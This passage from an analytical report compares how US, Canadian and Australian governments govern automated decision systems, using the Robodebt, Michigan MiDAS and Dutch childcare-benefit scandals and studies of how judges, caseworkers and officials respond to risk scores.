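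M-25-21 does not allow extensions. An agency that had not put a required practice in place by April 3, 2026 could waive the practice, run the system as a pilot, determine that the system was not high-impact, or stop using it.

### The April 2026 deadline

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every AI use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs filled in the risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Environmental Protection Agency relabeled a records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Five departments, including Justice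 and Homeland Security, had not posted an updated inventory when the article appeared.

Some of this relabeling may well be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for any decision, but relabeling a system also takes much less work than testing it.

Agencies seem to have used few waivers, and most mentioned none. The one that FedScoop describes in detail exempts a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Department of Energy does not class the tool as high-impact, so the tool should not have needed a waiver.

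AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally of OMB's consolidated file, counts what agencies reported for the 445 high-impact uses.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
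| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

OMB requires answers only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and the 445 include uses at earlier stages, so the blanks do not prove that agencies broke the rules. More worrying, only 16 of the 128 uses with an answer on appeals had a process in place. Agencies marked another 34 as not applicable, which could be right for a tool that makes no decision about anyone.

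Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some required information. That figure is hard to reconcile with the update from Veterans Affairs. If the department's 90 uses had complete information and made up less than 15% of the total, there would be more than 600 deployed high-impact uses, but agencies reported only 445 at any stage. Brookings probably used entries from before the update, or some of the department's answers may have been incomplete, so the true figure in mid-April is uncertain.

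A completed inventory field is also only the agency's claim. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed monitoring of that use as in progress and its independent review as not completed.

### Agencies that classify themselves

Critics object that each agency decides for itself whether it must do the extra work. In 2025, agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they had decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many gave the "principal basis" test as the reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventories for Brookings, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a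 loophole.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) marked only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 36% of uses at the Justice Department and 59% at Veterans Affairs. In 2024, its refugee office had flagged a tool that would sort reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommend which ones staff should handle first. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry, but it mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and HHS decided this use was not high-impact.

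The new label is defensible if the office dropped the ranking function, but the critics are right if it only changed the description. Even without ranking, a program that extracts the wrong facts could lead the office to overlook a child in danger. FedScoop could not establish whether HHS was misclassifying its uses of AI, and HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

The reply is that somebody has to classify more than 3,600 uses, and no outside body knows the programs well enough to do it from scratch. The Pentagon also lets its own officials decide which weapons are exempt from senior review. Most labels stayed in place after the change of administration. Of the 207 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 and that Brookings could match a year later, 175 kept a high-impact label, and eight other uses gained one. If agencies had been relabeling systems in bad faith on a large scale, fewer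 uses would probably have kept the label.

This is a good argument for letting agencies make the first classification, but not for making it final. An outside reviewer can find an agency that classifies badly without examining every use. The Small Business Administration, for example, had identified no high-impact uses in its inventory. In September 2026, its inspector general called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

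A clearer test would also help. Friedler suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which she considers much easier to determine than whether it is a principal basis for the decision. Canada uses almost exactly this test.

### Canada's scored assessment

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canada's directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. The directive would cover the disability examiner's program no matter how much weight she gave it. It would also cover the fixed rule that suspends payments, because it applies to automated systems generally and not only to AI.

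This broad scope is workable because a system's duties depend on its score. Before a system goes into production, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Answers to the risk questions add points for factors such as the type of decision, the algorithm, the data and the likely effect on people. The total, as a share of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels.

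| Level | Likely impact | Share of maximum score | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | 0–25% | The system |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | The system |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | Only a human |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | Only a human |

The tool takes 15% off the risk score if a department's mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the available points; otherwise, it takes off nothing.

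Suppose the immigration department builds a program that approves simple visitor visa applications by itself and sends the rest to officers. It uses personal data, it learned from past decisions in a way that is hard to explain, and a mistake could keep someone from a family funeral. But an applicant whom an officer refuses can usually apply again. If the answers added up to 55% of the maximum, an invented figure, the program would be at level III, and an officer would have to make the final decision on every application, including the simple ones.

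Now suppose the department consults outside experts, tests for bias, documents its data and sets up a way to challenge decisions, and this earns it more than 80% of the mitigation points. The score falls by 15%, from 55% to about 47%, which is level II. The program may then approve visas with no officer involved. The same reduction would bring any risk score between 51% and 58% down to level II.

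In this band, Canada lets a department replace a human decision with other safeguards. That seems broadly right, because an applicant is probably better off with a tested program and a working appeal than with an untested program and an officer who approves whatever it proposes. But the cutoffs are sharp, and the department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it can see which answers would let it avoid hiring more officers. The program might also harm applicants without refusing anyone, if officers come to treat "not simple" as a warning sign.

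Self-classification is therefore a problem in Canada too, though a smaller one. A fixed formula turns the answers into a level, and the department must publish the result, so outsiders have more to challenge than a statement that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Systems at level II or above must also be peer reviewed, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A level III system needs approval from the department's most senior civil servant, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. These approvals are the nearest civilian counterpart to the Pentagon's senior review, and the approval required depends on how much harm the system could do.

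### Exclusions and amendments

The directive binds federal departments, so it does not cover provincial welfare offices or city police. It applies to systems in production but not to those in test environments. The 2021 version also excluded national security systems, as M-25-21 does, so neither country's civilian rule was written for intelligence or targeting software.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has tightened the assessment requirements since then. The 2021 version required departments to update an assessment when the system's functions or scope changed. The later version also requires scheduled reviews, which should catch cases where the applicants have changed but the system has not. Departments must also release the results before the system goes into production, so that outsiders can object before anyone loses a visa or a benefit. After a fourth review, the Secretariat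 circulated further changes to the text in November 2024.

Public evidence on compliance seems thinner in Canada than in the United States. Readers can't tell from published assessments whether a department failed to assess a system it should have. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges and risks.

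### Where a weapon would land on the Canadian scale

The requirements in the Pentagon's directive depend partly on a weapon's effects. For instance, the directive has exemptions for defensive weapons that target only equipment. But the requirements depend mainly on who selects the target, so a small drone that picks its own targets can face more scrutiny than a much larger missile aimed by an operator.

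Canada's directive covers administrative decisions, not weapons. If its scale were applied to a lethal drone, the drone would presumably be rated level IV, because death is irreversible. A human would then have to make each final decision, which would rule out a drone that patrols a valley and attacks any tank it finds. The Pentagon's directive allows such a drone after senior review. For the gravest decisions, Canada's rule for civil servants is therefore stricter than the American rule for weapons, though for minor decisions it doesn't require human judgment on individual cases.

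If Canada replaced its rule with the human-judgment standard for weapons, applicants at levels III and IV would lose protection. A department could exercise careful judgment when it designed and tested a program, then use it to refuse applicants for a year without an officer reviewing any of their cases.

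## Automated decisions on welfare benefits

Benefits agencies were automating decisions on a large scale before most current rules on government AI existed. In three of the worst failures, officials had different roles. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed almost all human checks in its first online phase. Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer decide some fraud cases alone and involved staff in others. Dutch officials personally reviewed the families that a risk model picked out. Comparing the three cases may show how much a mandatory human decision would have helped, and how much of the harm came from the legal rule, the data, the burden of proof or the route of appeal.

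### How Robodebt created false debts

Many Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with the totals their employers had given the tax office. These totals covered longer periods, often a year, so the software divided each one evenly across the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

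Suppose a woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or $19,500 in all, and then loses her job. She claims a benefit of $550 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her employer's return lists the whole year as her period of employment, so the software spreads the $19,500 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $750 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, she appears to have received $300 too much in each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of $3,900. A 10% penalty brings this to $4,290, although she actually owes nothing. The figures are invented and the benefit rule is simplified, but the scheme followed these steps.

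A phone call to the employer would have exposed the mistake, and before Robodebt an official might well have made that call. Compliance officers used to contact recipients, examine their files and use legal powers to get information from employers, according to Royal Commission passages reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to go online and explain the discrepancy herself, sometimes for work she had done five years earlier. If she did not reply, or her details did not satisfy the department, the averaged figure stood. The letters did not explain the basis of the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so she might not have known what to disprove.

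The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the first online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). A whistleblower said in 2017 that staff could not check the system's results against evidence that the person or their employer had already provided.

Australia's Robodebt scheme asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, according to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Beach also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. He approved $475 million in compensation, on top of about $112 million from a 2021 settlement. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost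 to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

### Would a caseworker have stopped Robodebt?

Whether human review would have prevented the harm depends on what the caseworker had to do. The department had found 866,857 possible overpayments across three financial years, but its staff had previously reviewed only about 20,000 discrepancies for each year. At that pace, investigating them all would have taken more than 40 years. A rule that required a real investigation before each debt would therefore have prevented most of the harm, partly by making a scheme of that size impossible. The government would probably have lost little money, because the Commission thought staff had already found most of the genuine overpayments in the files they had reviewed.

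A simple sign-off would have achieved much less. If a caseworker sees a reported income of zero and an averaged income of $750, and her instructions treat the average as proof, she will approve the debt. The scheme's history supports this. Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, lists the first version as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". The Commission found that if the pilot's results had been repeated at full scale, 60% of interventions would have produced debts that were probably inaccurate because they rested on averaging. The department introduced a manual check in early 2017 but kept raising debts from averaged income for more than two years. Figures in the Australian Government's response to the Commission imply that about four-fifths of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came after the first online phase.

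The legal fault did not depend on automation either. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, declared that a debt was invalid if the department relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income. Under that declaration, the debt would have been just as invalid if an official had averaged the data by hand.

The tribunal that heard benefits appeals rejected averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it on everyone else. Winning an appeal cancels one person's debt but does little for people who do not know they can appeal, unless the agency has to follow the ruling in similar cases. The department also had legal advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, when he looked into the scheme.

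The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, none of which requires a person to approve every automated decision. For automated decisions, it asked for a clear route to review, a plain explanation of the process, and publication of the business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also proposed a body with power to audit such systems. Other recommendations concern appeals, such as a system for alerting the department's head to important tribunal rulings. The Commission also wanted more human contact, including face-to-face help for vulnerable people, and wanted staff to consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt. This is a stronger duty than approving a calculated figure, and it applies before an error starts to cost the person money.

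Robodebt used ordinary arithmetic, so OMB's rules for federal AI would not have covered a similar American scheme. Canada's directive would have.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) later told auditors that when information about a claim conflicts, MiDAS ordinarily opens an issue, sets any overpayment and fraud penalty, and sends out a questionnaire about the conflict and whether someone misrepresented the facts on purpose. Until August 2015, it could also find fraud without any staff member reviewing the case.

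The agency demanded roughly five times the benefits people had received, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

The later reviews allow a rough comparison between cases in which staff took part and cases in which they did not. The first row below comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and Route Fifty, the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the third from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

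| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share wrong or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | About 22,000 | 93% |
| Flagged by the computer, with some staff involvement (interim count) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| All cases in the final review | More than 62,000 | About 70% |

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved. This is the best evidence in any of the three scandals that human decisions help, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so staff may have handled cases with stronger evidence. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the findings were not upheld.

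In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter, which made her appear to have worked in weeks when she was unemployed. Robodebt involved essentially the same mistake two years later. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Without the averaging cases, about 1,900 of the remaining 9,500 cases were reversed, or 20%. A ban on averaging might therefore have reduced the error rate in cases handled by staff from 47.5% to around 20%, without changing how many people looked at each case.

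A reversal does not prove that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers were often reluctant to do, so some of these claimants may have worked while drawing benefits. But the original procedure let the agency call someone a fraud without showing which weeks she had worked, and it had no good basis for the accusation without that evidence.

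Human effort made more difference in the 15% of reversals where the agency reached the claimant and got new information. This again favors having reviewers investigate rather than just approve, since a reviewer who reads only the computer's file will not find facts that are missing from it.

The appeal system also failed. Fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the state auditor found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. The auditor also said people needed a better explanation of why they were accused, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In the final review, which covered people who had not appealed, the agency reversed about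 44,000 cases.

Michigan stopped fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and now requires trained staff to make them. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that the state refunded $20.8 million after the final review and later agreed to a $20 million settlement. In 2026 the state began introducing AI into food aid decisions, where reviewers will face much the same questions about evidence and notice.

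### Dutch families and the officials who reviewed them

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance and reclaimed it if they did not qualify. A risk model helped decide which parents a civil servant would check. NL Times reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analyzed applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks. The tax office has also admitted singling out about 11,000 families because of their dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2021).

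Officials then dealt with the cases, so there was a human in the loop. NL Times reports that one witness at a parliamentary hearing said, "They were not automated decisions. Someone purposefully made that decision." But Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials received no information about why the model had given a family a high risk score. An official who knows only that a family is "high risk" may look harder for a mistake, and has no way to see that the family's nationality contributed to the score.

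Careful review would not have removed the bias in selection. Suppose there are 10,000 Dutch-born parents and 10,000 parents born abroad, and that 10% of each group have a gap in their paperwork. The model sends 4% of the first group's files and 8% of the second's to officials, who treat these files alike and catch every gap in them but never see the rest. They penalize 40 Dutch-born parents and 80 parents born abroad, even though the two groups made mistakes equally often.

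The penalty itself did even more damage. For years, the tax office read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole allowance. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €8,000, and she could prove that she had paid only €1,700 of her €2,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, she might keep 80% of the €9,700 in proven costs and repay €240. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €8,000, and an official who reviewed her receipts carefully would still have had to demand that amount.

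In some cases, the tax office stopped an allowance without first sending a letter, so the parent had no chance to show that she had done nothing wrong. The number of such cases is now disputed. NL Times (2026) reports a claim by unnamed sources that the government wrongly compensated 20,000 parents as victims, since records suggest that many of them did receive letters. If the claim is right, there were fewer victims than the compensation figures imply, though a letter would not have protected anyone from the all-or-nothing rule.

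The highest administrative court upheld the rule until October 2019. The first parliamentary inquiry, which reported in December 2020, found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges all had a part in the affair (DutchNews.nl, *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). Efficiency and fraud prevention had left little or no room for individual circumstances, according to NL Times (2020). A second inquiry reached a similar conclusion about fraud policy more generally, and its members said all three branches of the state had been "blind to people and law" (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*, 2024).

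Requiring a human decision would not have prevented the Dutch scandal, because officials already made the decisions. The European right to human review would probably not have helped much, since it applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Showing officials the reasons for a score might have led some to object to the use of nationality. But a proportionate repayment rule and a court willing to apply it would have helped most families more.

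### Amsterdam's fraud model

Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system. Its Smart Check model used 15 pieces of information to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. In the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city claimed that the model chose cases better than staff could, and that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, including age and nationality.

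The city found bias in early tests of these claims and revised the model, but some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project, according to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. By contrast, Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

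The useful safeguards here were measurement and a city government prepared to act on the result. An investigator who receives ten flagged applications from women cannot tell whether the model flags women too often, because she does not see the applications it let through. An analyst with access to all the results has to compare the groups as a whole.

Bias remained a problem after the pilot ended, because someone still has to choose which applications to investigate. The city's early analysis had rated the existing process as less even-handed than the model. That analysis may have been too optimistic about Smart Check, but it is a reason to test human selection for bias in the same way.

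### Australia's new tools and the laws to govern them

In Australia, human assessors interview older people who need care at home, and software called the Integrated Assessment Tool uses the answers to set each person's level of funding. The tool became mandatory in November 2025, and assessors cannot override it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had declined were given less support. By July 2026, a Senate inquiry had heard of 834 requests for internal review.

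The case for a human decision is much better here than it was in Robodebt. The assessor has met the person and may know something the questions missed, such as that the person can climb the stairs only on a good day. An override would let the assessor use this knowledge. It would also let a lenient assessor give more than a strict one for the same needs, but the department could limit this by asking for written reasons and tracking how often each assessor overrides the tool. The Senate has passed a bill that would require such tools to support assessors' professional judgment instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed it by July.

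Disability support may be moving in the opposite direction. A government bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion or forming a judgment. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that it would make automated decisions harder to review. Parliament passed the bill in August 2026, according to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026).

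The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which guides officials who commission new laws, says that a system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that grant such authority, some with safeguards and some without. This authority settles whether a computer may decide, but not what evidence the decision needs, which was the main legal problem with Robodebt.

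A general law on automated decisions is still not close. In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to carry out the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own framework, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). In November the bill was still before the House, and the government had not said when it would publish its own draft, according to Báo Mới's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

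Chaney's bill would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments. This rule is relevant to disability support, but it would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because dividing a year's income by 26 involves no discretion. The duty to explain would have been more useful. If the department had written to tell the woman in the example that it assumed she earned $750 in every fortnight of the year, she could have replied that she lost her job halfway through.

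## What human reviewers do with risk scores and face matches

Requiring a person to review the software's output helps only if the reviewer sometimes overrules it, and mostly when it is wrong. Michigan's fraud reviews suggest that staff can do this to some extent, but the agency did not assign those cases at random. Trials and experiments provide clearer evidence. Most of them tested simple statistical scores from before 2025, so they are outdated as a guide to what AI can predict, but less so as a guide to how people treat advice.

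### Judicial discretion after *Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how the court relied on judges to guard against the tool's errors. Judges had to keep discretion over how much weight to give a score, and each score had to come with a list of concerns raised about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

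Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to show it to a judge who may use it only for sentences she would have reached anyway. The contradiction may be less complete than he suggests, since the finding about Loomis's own sentence need not apply to every later case. But the court's safeguard is weak in practice, because a judge who reads a list of general warnings learns that some scores are wrong and still has to work out whether the one in front of her is.

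### A randomized trial at bail hearings

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 first hearings after arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, to test whether a risk score helps a judge. At these hearings, the judge either sets cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and about eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then turns the score into a recommendation. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the score and recommendation.

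The judge's mistakes are hard to measure. A missed court date shows that she was wrong to accept a signature bond, but when she sets cash bail, nobody knows whether the person would have turned up without it.

Randomly choosing which cases come with recommendations partly solves this problem. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without recommendations and 1,000 with them, and gives signature bonds to 750 people in each group. Of those 750, 600 behave and 150 do not in the group without recommendations, compared with 630 and 120 in the group with them. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave on a signature bond. The group with recommendations has 30 more of these people on signature bonds, so it must have 30 fewer facing cash bail needlessly. It also has 30 fewer bad releases, so the recommendations prevented 60 mistakes in all, even though nobody can say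 which people the judge needlessly required cash bail from.

The real trial found no significant improvement of this kind. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published show how the judge used the advice.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
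| Signature bond despite a recommendation of cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Cash bail despite a recommendation of a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge about six percentage points more likely to agree with it, but she still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, so she was far from approving them automatically. Her skepticism was mostly justified, since the researchers estimated that the formula alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved without it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge, though a result from 2024 is weak evidence about current models.

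Human judgment in Dane County protected people from a rather harsh formula, but seeing its scores did not noticeably improve the decisions. These findings rest on interim data from one county. The researchers also evaluated decisions by whether the person would have missed court or reoffended, and a judge may care about other things, such as whether a defendant would lose his job if jailed. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions less harsh for women at every level of risk and stricter for men it rated as risky.

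*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to the advice.

### When overriding a score is not a mistake

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened when Virginia gave its judges risk scores for felony sentencing. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter ones to low-scoring defendants, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend.

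This leniency is an error if judged by risk alone, but it may be appropriate in sentencing, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A reviewer may depart from a prediction because she has a different goal, and in that case her departure is little evidence of whether she can spot a bad prediction.

Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release people, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, according to research that Green collected. In Kentucky, the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarizes a study by Alex Albright that traced this to two causes: judges in whiter counties followed the scores more, and judges overrode low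 and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

An agency that tracks only how often its staff override the software cannot distinguish leniency toward young defendants from bias against Black defendants. It would need to record the reasons for overrides and compare them across groups.

A score can also change how people weigh competing goals. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government home-improvement loans. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate, but it also led them to give risk more weight in their decisions, which widened the racial gap in detention and reduced the aid they approved. Judges and loan officers may react less, since the participants were lay people with nothing at stake. The finding still matters for any rule that relies on a human to balance competing goals,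 because the software may change how she balances them without her noticing.

### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best field evidence in favor of human review comes from a software fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the tool, which rates each report from 1 to 20 using records on welfare, crime and behavioral health. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the report for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

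The county later discovered that the tool had received some incorrect data, often zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including some from before the county began using the tool.

Screeners investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but they shifted toward reports with high scores. They also used their own judgment. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15 and the true score was higher, they investigated almost 60% of the reports, compared with around 30% of other reports with the same displayed scores. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports that the tool had underrated, compared with 15% of the other investigated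 reports in that range. The screeners had thus picked out families whom their colleagues also thought needed help.

Workers were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Except at the top of the scale, they treated overrated reports much like correctly rated ones. Perhaps needlessly investigating a family seemed the safer mistake, although it is a serious intrusion.

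De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, but they suggest some likely reasons. The workers heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which were often correct even when the tool's copy was not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who start after a tool arrives may never acquire that skill, so an agency's results could be good in the first year and worse ten years later. Many of the errors were mild, and the study was a retrospective analysis, not an experiment.

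The Allegheny workers had a source of information other than the computer's answer, which Robodebt's reviewers and the Dutch officials mostly lacked. This probably explains more than any difference in diligence.

### Aircraft, cadets and civil servants

For security work, most of the evidence is from surveys. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer, and respondents could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had already been tested extensively.

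People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. The advice was sometimes right, so these figures measure reliance more than bias. If the pattern holds for officials, a short introductory course on AI might increase their trust in it.

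In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. When an AI gave advice in the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

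The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice, rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials compared with the public's 45.1%. Both groups therefore lost far more by ignoring the AI than by trusting it. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when its testing was unfinished, which gives agencies a reason to tell reviewers how well a system has performed in tests.

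It is less clear that military training produced the difference. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, and they were already much better at the task. They answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, while the public answered 52% correctly, which is barely better than guessing between two possible answers. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores, but the groups may differ in other ways. Cadets are also students, and a wrong answer in the survey would not have killed anyone.

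The task also leaves out the hardest part of reviewing a target. A cadet could see the aircraft, but someone reviewing an outdated database entry may see nothing that contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues add that orders can also cause over-reliance, if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They think this is closer to what happened with Lavender, and that the early reports of approvals within seconds are probably incorrect.

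Officials in civilian government may also follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. In all three, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants were not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, which was then in the news, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, they may become less alert as attention to the scandal declines.

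### Pooled experiments, including generative AI

Results differ widely between studies. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when the human was better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. A plausible explanation for the losses is that a reviewer less accurate than the software corrects some of its mistakes but overrules many of its right answers.

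In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers up to October 2026, measuring each difference in standard deviations so they could combine studies that use different scales.

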